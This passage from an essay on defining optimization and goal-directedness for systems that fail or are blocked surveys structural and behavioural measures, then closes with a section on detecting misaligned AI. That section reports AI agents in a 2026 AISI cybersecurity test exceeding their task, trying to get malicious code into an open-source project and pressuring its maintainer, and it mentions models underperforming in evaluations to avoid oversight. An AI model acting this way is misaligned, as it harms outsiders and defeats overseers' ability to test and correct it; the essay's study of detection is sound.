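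So a convergence-based definition can find an optimizing system in all four environments, but only by changing the target. The new target is a good plan in a memory cell, whereas the question was whether the robot is trying to reach the charger. The search can also converge on a plan that fails, as it does in the room with hidden rollers. With the circle, a search over constructions of up to 50 steps converges on the best of them, but a search with no limit on length never settles, because there is always a better approximation.

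One commenter rejected Skalse's distinction, arguing that every solver optimizes part of its environment because it runs on a physical computer and has to rearrange the matter in it to produce an answer. Skalse had anticipated a similar objection in his post. He compared a computer that solves large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs while also trying to stop people from turning it off. Only the second optimizes the state of the computer it runs on, and it may be the worse solver. He pointed the commenter to this comparison and added that people should examine carefully whether the distinction holds in a given case.

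### Solvers that take one step

Some programs find the best answer without starting from an estimate and improving it. A commenter on Flint's essay objected that his definition inherently requires time, because the system must start outside the target set and end inside it. The commenter described a solver that derives a formula for a function's slope and then solves algebraically for the point where the slope is zero. Given x² − 6x + 10, for example, such a solver derives the slope 2x − 6 and returns 3.

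Flint replied that one-step methods are rarer in practice than they seem, because most numerical solvers iterate internally. He conceded that people would ordinarily call one-step methods optimization and that his definition excludes them. But he was interested in processes that recover from errors, and one-step methods do not. If somebody changes the 6 in 2x − 6 to an 8 during the calculation, the solver returns 4 instead of 3, and nothing corrects it.

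That fairly describes what he wanted to define, but the contrast is less clear-cut than it sounds. The square-root program recovers only from changes to its estimate, and a one-step solver has no estimate to change.

One-step solvers cause less trouble when the target is in the outside world. A robot could calculate each command in a single step and still reach the charger from every tile, and each new command would correct for any push. The crude missile already works this way. It calculates each correction with a single multiplication, and all the convergence happens in its flight path.

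### Defining a planner by its workings

A structural definition classifies a system by how it works, so applying it doesn't require a better environment. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. On this account, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it physically implements, not on its input-output behaviour.

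The robot's program is therefore an optimizer in all four environments, and so is the program that tries to square the circle. The crude missile isn't an optimizer, however reliably it hits its target, and neither is the one-step solver, which doesn't search.

Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with neural networks that become optimizers during training without anyone intending it. They distinguish the objective that such a network uses in its search from its "behavioral objective", which a perfect observer would infer from what it does. A brick also has a behavioral objective, but an empty one, because it amounts to doing whatever the brick does. The robot with cut wires behaves like a brick, so its behavioral objective may be just as empty, even though the objective in its search is still to reach the charger.

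Many AI systems are easier to observe from the outside than to take apart, so researchers would like to know when behaviour reveals structure. Alex Altair of Dovetail takes up this question in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), following an earlier version in John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent has three parts:

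- a world-model, which it updates as observations come in;
- a planning module, which finds possible actions and uses the world-model to predict their results;
- a representation of its values, which it uses to choose among those results.

He then imagines running every policy (anything that turns observations into actions) in every environment of a diverse class. He scores each policy on its overall performance and discards those that do badly. The question is whether the remaining policies must have something like the three parts.

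A policy can succeed in many environments without being much of an agent if the environments are too simple. For example, a policy that keeps to the left-hand wall gets out of any maze without loops. Look-up tables are another problem, because they can match any policy by listing the right action for every sequence of observations. Altair proposes excluding them by limiting the length of a policy's description. If each observation can take two values, a table for a run of 20 steps needs more than a million rows for the last step alone.

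The robot example shows why the diversity of environments matters. In the robot's usual room, a table with 25 rows, one for each starting tile, could replace the planner. If every tile might be blocked or free, there would be more than 33 million possible layouts, and a table covering them all would be far longer than the planner.

Altair hopes for a theorem that gives the least agent structure a policy could have, given its length, running time and performance. He and his team have not proved one, and he stresses that the problem isn't yet precise enough to be a conjecture. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* argues that either outcome would be welcome. If good performance does imply agent structure, observers can bound how agentic a system is without examining its internals. If it doesn't, there may be capable systems that are not agents, and Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous.

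Even with a proof, we could conclude little about the unsuccessful planner, which has the structure but performs poorly. A low score would put the minimum amount of structure near zero, and a minimum of zero is compatible with any amount. However, Altair measures performance across the whole class of environments, so the robot's failure in one bad room need not lower its score much. The class also includes rules for what each action does, so whoever chooses the class decides which ways of connecting the program to its environment count.

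### Planning inside trained networks

A structural definition is useful only if researchers can recognize the structure, which is easy in a program they wrote but hard in one that training produced. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, relies on two main kinds of evidence. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read some fact, such as the position of a piece, from a network's internal activity. In activation patching, researchers copy internal activity from one run into another and check whether the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, rates patching as strong evidence of cause and effect but notes that it takes a lot of resources.

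Some of the clearest results come from games. Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that a chess network had learned to look ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends their analysis to longer plans and alternative moves. Other researchers have found that some language models represent words before writing them, for instance when composing poetry.

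*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), the study most relevant to failure, analyses a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network's path channels hold the path along which it will move a box, and its plan extension kernels, which are small sets of weights, extend that path. The paper criticizes much earlier work for showing what a network represents, or for isolating single mechanisms, without describing the whole algorithm.

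This network fails on a large level of 40 by 40 squares. Its plan fades and cannot grow beyond 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers adjusted the weights, the agent got halfway through the level by step 100.

The network plans but fails on this level, and researchers can watch its plan fade instead of inferring the plan from a success. It is also incompetent in the sense used here, since nothing blocks or misleads it. Under a convergence-based definition, it could still count as an optimizer because it can solve smaller levels without modification. The run with adjusted weights could not support that classification, because the adjustment changed the network itself.

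Researchers may not get equally clear results for the largest AI systems. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a small language model, and explaining planning or deception in the most advanced models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the field's scope and standards as still evolving. It also notes that a network trained on chess or Go may settle on solutions its developers did not anticipate. A network might therefore plan in a way no textbook describes, and researchers who find no search in it may have looked for the wrong thing.

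### Objections to structural definitions

It is unclear what counts as search. The robot's program clearly searches, since it scores 625 plans one after another. A look-up table does not search, and a network that extends a path square by square lies somewhere between the two. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent objectives they worry about. Altair treats agent structure as a matter of degree, with ideal agents at the top of the scale and look-up tables perhaps at the bottom. This removes the need for a sharp line, but nobody has yet said how to measure the degree.

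Humans may also fail to qualify. Hubinger and colleagues treat them as optimizers and refer to an objective function stored in the human brain. Critics reply that presumably no part of the brain explicitly encodes one. One proposed fix requires only that someone could work out the objective fairly easily by inspecting the mechanism, without running the whole process to see where it ends up.

The following line of code shows what the repair would allow:

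y_next = y(1.5 − xy²/2)

If x is 4 and y starts at 0.4, successive values are about 0.47, 0.498 and 0.5. The rule brings y closer to 1/√x each time, although that goal isn't written anywhere in it. A mathematician would recognize the rule as Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations, and know its purpose, but someone unfamiliar with the method would have to run it to find out. Whether a goal can be identified "fairly easily" by inspection therefore depends on who is inspecting, and nobody can yet do this for the human brain.

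The remaining objection is that a planner connected to nothing may not count as an agent. In the discussion of Skalse's post, one commenter imagined a very powerful solver that is given a complete description of how the world works and finds actions that would achieve some goal. When asked about a version that finds plans but never carries them out, the commenter thought it was more like an ordinary solver. *Decomposing Agency* (2024) similarly argues that some systems could supply useful plans for a user's goals without having goals of their own in any meaningful sense. A phone's route planner searches for the best way to the station without trying to get there itself.

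Another commenter suggested separating the two by defining an agent as an optimizer that searches over its own possible actions. The route planner is not an agent under this definition, because it searches over its user's movements. The robot's program is one, even after someone cuts the wires, because it searches over commands to its own motors.

This reply is convincing for a robot that used to have working motors. But if the program never had a body, "its own action" can refer only to the way its map links commands to movements, which depends on what the symbols in the map stand for. If we swap the labels "east" and "north" throughout the program, the same search describes a different journey. With a structural definition, we can establish that such a program searches and how it scores its plans. But we can't say it is looking for a charger until someone connects it to a room or supplies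 an interpretation, as with the lamp machine.

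## Measures that do not require success

A structural definition can classify a planner that never succeeds, but applying it requires looking inside the planner. Several researchers have instead looked only at outward behaviour and scored systems numerically rather than by whether they reach their targets. A missile that passes 4 m from a ship can then get some credit for coming close.

### Bits of optimization

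Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how small a target an agent has hit. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and works out what share of them are at least as good as the one that happened. The agent's optimization power is

bits = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

Each additional bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. An outcome in the best thousandth of the possibilities is worth about 10 bits, and one in the best millionth about 20. As Flint notes in *The ground of optimization*, this measure depends on how improbable the final state is, while his own definition depends on whether the system recovers from disturbances.

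To score the crude missile, suppose that closer to the ship is always better, and that by chance alone the missile would be equally likely to end up anywhere within 200 m on either side. The table gives the scores for the earlier flights, which all started 200 m to the right.

| Flight | Final distance from the ship | Share of the spread at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.2 m | 0.1% | 10 |
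| Power lost after six steps | 3.1 m | 1.6% | 6 |
| Steady gust | 4.2 m | 2.1% | 5.6 |
| Biased sensor | 9.8 m | 4.9% | 4.4 |
| Correction strength 2.2 | 1,240 m | 100% | 0 |

Three of the four failures now score above zero. The missile in the gust misses, but it does better than about 98% of the outcomes chance would produce. The overcorrecting missile still scores zero, because it misses by more than a kilometre and every position in the spread is better than that.

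A planner that affects nothing is also scored by where the robot ends up. If someone cuts the robot's wires while it is in a corner of the 25-tile room, it scores 0, because every tile is at least as close to the charger as the robot is. If they cut the wires while it is on the charger, it scores 4.6 bits for sitting there.

The near misses get credit only because the preferences rank some misses above others. If all that matters is whether the missile passes within 1 m, a hit scores 7.6 bits and every miss scores 0. Somebody has to decide that missing by 4 m is better than missing by 100 m. Ranking misses by distance is reasonable for a missile with a large warhead, but similar partial credit is not reasonable for a thief who gets all but one digit of a safe's combination right.

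The scores also depend on what we think would happen without any optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposals, calls this a default distribution and interprets it as our beliefs about the outcome if we do nothing or take some default action. If the missile's default spread were 2,000 m on either side instead of 200 m, the first four flights would each gain 3.3 bits, and the overcorrecting missile would score 0.7. But an unguided missile that flew straight on from the same start would score 3.3.

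Comparing each flight with an unguided one avoids giving credit for a lucky start. An unguided missile scores 8.6 bits if it starts half a metre off line, and averages 1.4 bits over all starts within 200 m. With a correction strength of 0.5, guidance always adds 10 bits to the unguided score. Guidance that overcorrects lowers the score, for example from 4.3 bits to 1.7 for a start 10 m off line.

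### Finding the preferences

Any outcome can get a high score if we suppose that somebody wanted exactly that outcome. Yudkowsky gives the example of 30 coin flips that land in a random-looking order. If a mind wanted that particular order, it has exerted 30 bits of optimization.

He answers that describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten our total description of events. Specifying the order of the coin flips takes 30 bits, so supposing that a mind wanted that order saves nothing. The same answer rules out treating a field as the target of a missile that lands there, at least if the missile flies only once.

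It doesn't help with the biased missile, which flies many times and always ends up in the same place. If we suppose that its target is the ship, its flight from 200 m scores 4.4 bits. If we suppose that its target is a point 10 m to the left of the ship, the same flight scores 9.9. Picking that point out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, but this only has to be done once, and each flight saves roughly 5.6. After two flights, the description in which the missile makes no mistake is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same bias in favour of explanations without mistakes.

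Yudkowsky also requires that no description without goals be better. If a coin always lands heads, saying so is simpler than saying that it wants to land heads. An engineer who knows the missile's equation can predict every step without attributing desires to it, while the ship's crew can predict only where the missile will end up. Yudkowsky accepts that this criterion depends on what the observer knows.

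A commenter raised a statistical objection. If we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there is no optimizer, even though chance would produce an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries. Similarly, if working missiles almost always pass within 1 m, a 4.2 m miss suggests that this one isn't working, unless we know about the gust.

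### Kosoy's review and her own measure

In a critical review below *The ground of optimization*, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy points out that arriving in a target set is all or nothing, while improbability varies continuously. She also finds utility functions more natural than target sets for describing agents. Her main complaint is that Flint leaves out learning, which she considers essential to an agent. Without it, she argues, a theory of the risks from optimization would have to cover runaway global warming and pandemics (because bacteria optimize for infection), even though these problems need quite different solutions from AI.

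Kosoy proposed her own measure in 2020. The goal-directed intelligence of a policy π is at least g if there is some utility function U and some prior ζ over the worlds it might be in such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π on average satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object, and D is a penalty for a prior that differs greatly from ζ₀, a standard prior that favours simple worlds. A policy therefore scores well if the programs that match its performance are all much longer than the shortest description of its goal and beliefs.

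A policy's score cannot exceed its own length minus these costs, because every policy does as well as itself. A brick's policy is very short, so its score is close to zero whatever goal we assign it. The crude missile's rule of halving its error is also short, so it cannot score highly either, even when the missile hits. Inventing a goal such as "do exactly what this policy does" doesn't raise the score, because describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy.

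The measure averages over supposed worlds, so a policy need not succeed in the actual one. The robot with cut wires sends the same commands as before, so its score does not change if we treat the commands as its actions and suppose a class of ordinary rooms. But the policy must still do well in some of the supposed worlds. If it gets the worst possible result in all of them, every other policy does at least as well, including the shortest, and the score falls to almost nothing.

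The measure is hard to use on real systems for two reasons. No general method can calculate K, because no program can find the shortest program for every output. Choosing the prior also brings back the difficulty about Alice and her paintings, because the two opposite accounts of why she presses the button are about equally long.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how well we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it has a certain goal. Entropy here means how random a policy is.

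The calculation starts with a utility function U. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, we find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of models, from an agent that serves the goal perfectly to one that acts at random, so the measure does not assume that the system is competent. We then choose the model that best predicts the actual policy π and compare its predictions with pure guessing:

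MEG(π) = max over models m of E[ Σ ( log m(action) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum covers every decision, n is the number of available actions, m(action) is the probability the model gave the action the system took, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese either to its left or to its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. This model's average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

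This measure handles obstacles well because rescaling a utility function does not change the score. Suppose a thief snatches the cheese away 99% of the time, whatever the mouse does. The mouse now rarely eats, but going towards the cheese is still better than going away from it, and a mouse that goes towards it 80% of the time still scores 0.19. The score would be the same if the thief failed only once in a million times.

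If the thief always succeeds, however, the score drops to zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot influence, because all policies then achieve the same utility and the only model left is the one that acts at random. The robot with cut wires therefore scores zero for reaching the charger, and so does the man who searches for matches in a locked room that has none.

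Sometimes an observer can avoid this by choosing a nearer target. Another of their theorems shows that if a system's actions affect a goal only through some intermediate result, and utility functions can depend on either, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the goal. Suppose the robot's wires are intact but the charger is dead. The robot scores zero for charging its battery, but it can still score highly for reaching the charger's tile.

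MEG handles a misinformed mouse less well. If a trick reverses the smell, the mouse may always walk away from the cheese. It again scores 0.69, because MEG gives a policy that always does the worst thing the same score as one that always does the best. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative if the system does worse than chance. That would distinguish the two policies, but it would not distinguish a deceived mouse from one that dislikes cheese.

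The score also depends on which actions the observer counts as possible. Suppose an observer records only whether the overcorrecting missile turns left or right at each of its ten steps. Each turn is 2.2 times the missile's error, so turning towards the correct line multiplies the error by 1.2, and turning away would multiply it by 3.2. The missile always turns towards the line, so it gets the maximum score of 6.9 for ending as close to the ship as these options allow. But if the observer lists five possible correction strengths, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.2, the missile always picks the worst, 2.2. It then scores 16.1, again the maximum, or −16.1 with the negative sign.

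MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a small simulated grid in which an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. They replaced some of a good policy's moves with random ones and measured its MEG score for the grid's actual goal. The score was 2.4 with 10% random moves, 0.20 with 50%, and less than 0.01 with 90%. Random mistakes therefore lower the score, even if the agent's aim has not changed.

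In another experiment, the researchers made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four. The best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 21.4, then to 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. Many policies succeed at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of an aim. When the researchers used a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agent was heading for the nearest squares and a narrower goal described its behaviour better.

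MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has practical limits. Calculating it requires running other policies in the same environment, so a recording of the system is not enough. It may also take too much computation for large systems. An observer who measures the wrong variables can miss a goal altogether. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that a low score does not mean that a system has no goal.

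### How much of its ability a system uses

Tom Everitt, one of the researchers behind MEG, later worked on a measure that treats incompetence differently. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, tend to equate goal-directedness with performance. They instead compare a system's performance with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

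GD = (actual − random) / (attainable − random)

A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than acting at random.

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it any number of times, with a typical error of about 10% per reading. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages only 16.2 cm. It scores 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that measures less well and could average at most 16.2 cm scores 1 if it reaches that average.

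To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested its abilities separately. For example, they asked models only to estimate the height of one block. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three readings and averaged them to 9.26 cm, while the true height was 9.46 cm. The researchers then simulated how well a model with errors of that size would do at the whole task.

Besides building the tallest tower, the models had to work out how to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build such towers despite random disturbances and distracting text, and do the same without knowing the heights in advance. The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times, with three, four and five blocks.

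Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall a little short when they had to measure blocks as part of a larger task. Every model took fewer measurements in the larger task than when it only had to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them, and its towers were not the best possible.

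The scores measured how fully each model used its abilities. No model was perfect at building equal towers despite the disturbances, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very highly because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement on its own but no better than other models at the larger task.

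To check whether the models were just losing track of long conversations, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they handled the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

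The researchers also tested persistence after failure. They asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapsed at a certain height, and checked whether the models tried again. Outside the Gemini family, models that scored higher on the main tasks tended to rebuild more. Psychologists run a similar test on people by giving them anagrams that sometimes have no solution and measuring how long they keep trying. Persistence can thus be evidence of a goal even if the goal is impossible, though it is weaker evidence for language models because they sometimes get stuck repeating the same output.

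All eight models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies. It also excluded runs in which a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100, so its results are more informative about half-hearted attempts than about complete failures. The formula is undefined for a system that can affect nothing. The robot with cut wires does as well as it can, but its actual, attainable and random performance are equal, so its score is zero divided by zero.

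The estimate of ability must also be right. Everitt and colleagues assume that a model is at least as motivated on a small subtask as on the whole task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites work on models that underperform during evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. If the model that could average 16.8 cm held back on the height test and seemed able to average only 16.2 cm, its score would rise from 0.67 to 1.

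### Inferring goals from failed attempts

People often recognize what somebody is trying to do without calculating a score or seeing them succeed. *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995) tested whether 18-month-old children can do this. Some children watched an adult try and fail to perform actions on objects, such as hanging a loop on a prong, which the adult missed three times, or pulling the ends off a toy dumbbell. Other groups saw the completed actions or control demonstrations.

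The children could then handle the objects themselves. Those who had seen only failures completed the intended actions as often as those who had seen successes. They did not just copy the adult's movements, which would have meant dropping the loop on the table.

In a second experiment, Meltzoff replaced the adult with a mechanical device that traced the same movements. This time the children did not produce the intended actions. He concluded that children of this age understand people, but not inanimate objects, in terms of goals and intentions. The result might instead mean that they are less inclined to imitate machines.

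The experiment partly answers Scheffler's complaint that an observer can ascribe goals only on the basis of past success. The children did not need to see these attempts succeed, but they had over a year's experience of people, who often do succeed, and of how objects fit together. An observer of an unfamiliar machine would have no comparable experience to rely on.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that draws similar inferences. Some earlier methods assumed that an agent could always achieve its goal, so they could not work out the goal of an agent that had made an irreversible mistake. The program instead models an agent that plans only a limited distance ahead, carries out part of the plan and then plans again.

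The program starts with a list of possible goals and applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

To estimate the last term, the program simulates planners that pursue each goal. Each simulated planner gets a random limit on how many situations it may examine before acting, with very short and very long searches both unlikely. The program keeps many guesses about the agent's goal and plan, gives more weight to those that match what the agent does, and extends the plans only as it observes new actions.

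In one example, an agent in a maze of locked doors wants a blue gem. It uses its first key to get closer, without realizing that it needs to collect two other keys first, and never reaches the gem. The program still identifies the blue gem as the agent's goal.

In an invented example, suppose the goal is equally likely to be a blue gem or a red one. A short-sighted planner would waste the key on that door 30% of the time if it wanted the blue gem, but only 2% of the time if it wanted the red one. Seeing the mistake then raises the probability that the goal is the blue gem from 50% to 94%. An observer who assumed perfect planning would give the mistake a probability of zero under both goals and could conclude nothing from it.

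Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an established way of inferring rewards from behaviour, and often needed orders of magnitude less computation. It could infer goals from both failed plans and plans that involved backtracking.

The same approach works for the overcorrecting missile, which got no credit under bits of optimization. If we assume that the missile always corrects by a fixed multiple of its distance from its target, we can work out both the multiple and the target from its successive positions. Suppose we see it at 200 m, −240 m and 288 m. Only a multiple of 2.2 and a target at 0 m, where the ship is, fit these positions, so we can identify the ship as the target even though the missile misses by over a kilometre.

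That conclusion is reliable only if the assumption behind it is correct. Someone who thought the missile was fleeing from a point would calculate the same point and infer the opposite goal. For the biased missile, we would infer a target 10 m to the left of the ship. The model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues has a similar weakness, because its planners start from the actual state of the world. Using it, we would probably infer that Alice wants to destroy paintings, unless someone extended the model to account for her beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann's result explains why some such assumption is unavoidable.

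### Verdicts on three failures

The table compares these measures with the definitions discussed earlier. The thwarted system is the missile in the 2 m gust, the misinformed one is the missile with the biased sensor, and the one that never succeeds is a planner that has never had a body. For both missiles, the question is whether they are optimizing for hitting the ship.

| Definition or measure | Thwarted missile | Misinformed missile | Planner without a body | What someone must assume |
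|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival reading | No | No | No | A target set, a basin and a deadline |
| Dispositional reading | Yes, if still air is a suitable condition | No, unless an accurate sensor is a suitable condition | Depends on how we connect it to a body | Which conditions are suitable |
| Structural definition | No, because it does not search | No, because it does not search | Yes | What counts as search |
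| Bits of optimization | 5.6 bits | 4.4 bits | None | A ranking of outcomes and what chance would produce |
| Kosoy's measure | A low score at most, because its rule is short | A low score at most, because its rule is short | Possibly a high score | What counts as an action and a way to measure program length |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | Can be positive, since its steering affects the result | Can be positive, but cannot separate a false belief from a different goal | Zero | The relevant actions and outcomes, and the ability to try other policies |
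| Share of ability used | Full, if the estimate of its ability allows for the gust | Full, if the estimate of its ability allows for the bias | Undefined | Subtasks that reveal its full ability |
| Goal inference | Identifies the ship, if the observer knows about the wind | Identifies a point 10 m to the left, unless the observer knows about the bias | Nothing to infer from | A list of possible goals and a model of how the system pursues them |

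## Detecting misaligned AI systems that fail or are blocked

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers but also keeps trying to send money to an unapproved account. The bank's software rejects every attempt, so after a year the account is still empty. An auditor who looked only at where the money went would find nothing wrong.

The safety argument against judging AI systems by their results generalizes from cases like this one:

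1. A misaligned system does not reach its target if it is too weak or if something blocks it.
2. A test that looks for arrival at the target therefore does not flag the system.
3. The system may become more capable, or the obstacle may disappear.
4. Developers can correct a misaligned system more safely before it is able to succeed than afterwards.

The test therefore misses the system during the period when detecting it would be most useful.

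The first two premises are nearly true by definition. The third is a modest empirical claim, since developers keep replacing models with stronger ones and a software update could remove the bank's check. The fourth is a practical judgement that few people would dispute.

A gradual increase in ability can produce a sudden increase in success. Suppose a system attempts a harmful plan in every run, and the plan succeeds only if the system gets all 20 independent steps right.

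| Chance of getting each step right | Attempts in 100 runs | Expected successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 100 | 12 |
| 97% | 100 | 54 |
| 99% | 100 | 82 |

If each step succeeds 70% of the time, a tester who counts successes would need about 1,250 runs on average to see one, while a tester who counts attempts would see one in the first run. Real systems can often retry a step, so successes would appear somewhat earlier.

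### A model together with its safeguards

Flint would treat the payments agent and the bank's software as one system, and that system does not tend towards money ending up in the unapproved account. With a more careless bank, the same agent would be part of a system that does. Both verdicts are correct, and the company may care most about the first because it means its money is safe.

Problems arise when someone uses the verdict on the whole system to decide what to do with one part. An engineer might notice that the company has never lost money this way and remove the check to speed up payments. But an effective safeguard leaves few losses to justify keeping it. The engineer could have learned why the check was there from the log of rejected payments.

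### The AISI incident

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported a real case of blocked attempts in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. To measure the models' full abilities, they gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour.

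In ten runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was involved in nine of the ten runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
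| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some of the 19 actions had limited effects.

If the target set contains the states in which the project has accepted the code, the agent never reached that set. AISI discovered the attempt only because its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, which led staff to review the agents' actions.

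It is also unclear which target set to use. AISI thinks the agent did all this to complete the challenge, which was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. If retrieving the data is the target, the agent was pursuing what its testers had asked for. Getting the code accepted was an unintended means of doing so, and a test would flag the agent only if somebody had listed such means beforehand. AISI had not anticipated this one and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

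Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The test conditions also encouraged the behaviour. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope, though it also behaved this way in some runs with the correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or tell when the agent understood that its actions were real.

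### Systems that cannot succeed yet

A system that cannot succeed, such as the robot with cut wires, poses little danger now, so testers can reasonably concentrate on systems that can. This reasoning is weaker for the agent that the maintainer stopped, because AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

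Maintainers are less likely to stop every attempt as the number of attempts grows. If they catch malicious code 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will get through. A failed attempt can therefore be a sign that the model is already dangerous. If the obstacle is reliable, the attempt is mainly a warning about what the model would do without it.

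The objection is right that a developer with limited time should look first at systems that both attempt harm and come close to achieving it. But to find them, the developer has to record attempts and abilities separately, and a test based on whether a system reaches its target combines the two into a single result.

### Evaluations that score attempts

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* similarly separates capability evaluations, which test what models can do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether they will misbehave. After the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran an alignment evaluation of eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. In each scenario, an agent had already failed several times at a cybersecurity challenge with a clearly stated target. The internet was also simulated, so the agents could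 not affect anyone.

The researchers recorded how far each run got through five stages, from investigating an uninvolved third party to trying to deliver malicious code to it. An agent only had to make the attempt to reach the last stage. If an agent stopped earlier, they looked for the reason in its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do.

| Model | Runs that reached the last stage | Main reason for stopping earlier |
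|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but they seem to have stopped for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mainly wrote that going further would be harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mainly wrote about practical difficulties. GPT-5.5 also sometimes developed and tested an attack, which Opus 5.5 never did. These stated reasons are only indicative, because the models often gave several and nobody can verify that a chain of thought reflects what determined the behaviour.

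Scoring attempts only partly avoids the problem with scoring arrival, because an agent can also fail before it makes an attempt. Opus 4.8, for example, often hit the limit on how much text it could process, and Järviniemi and colleagues think it might have attempted more deliveries in longer runs. Scoring several stages helps because an agent that gets stuck partway still leaves evidence of what it was trying to do.

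The results also somewhat support the premise that abilities may grow. The share of runs reaching the last stage rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, and from 0% to 7% to 32% across three successive OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that practical barriers may have held back the weaker models. But the models were trained differently, and Anthropic's later models scored far lower than Mythos 5.

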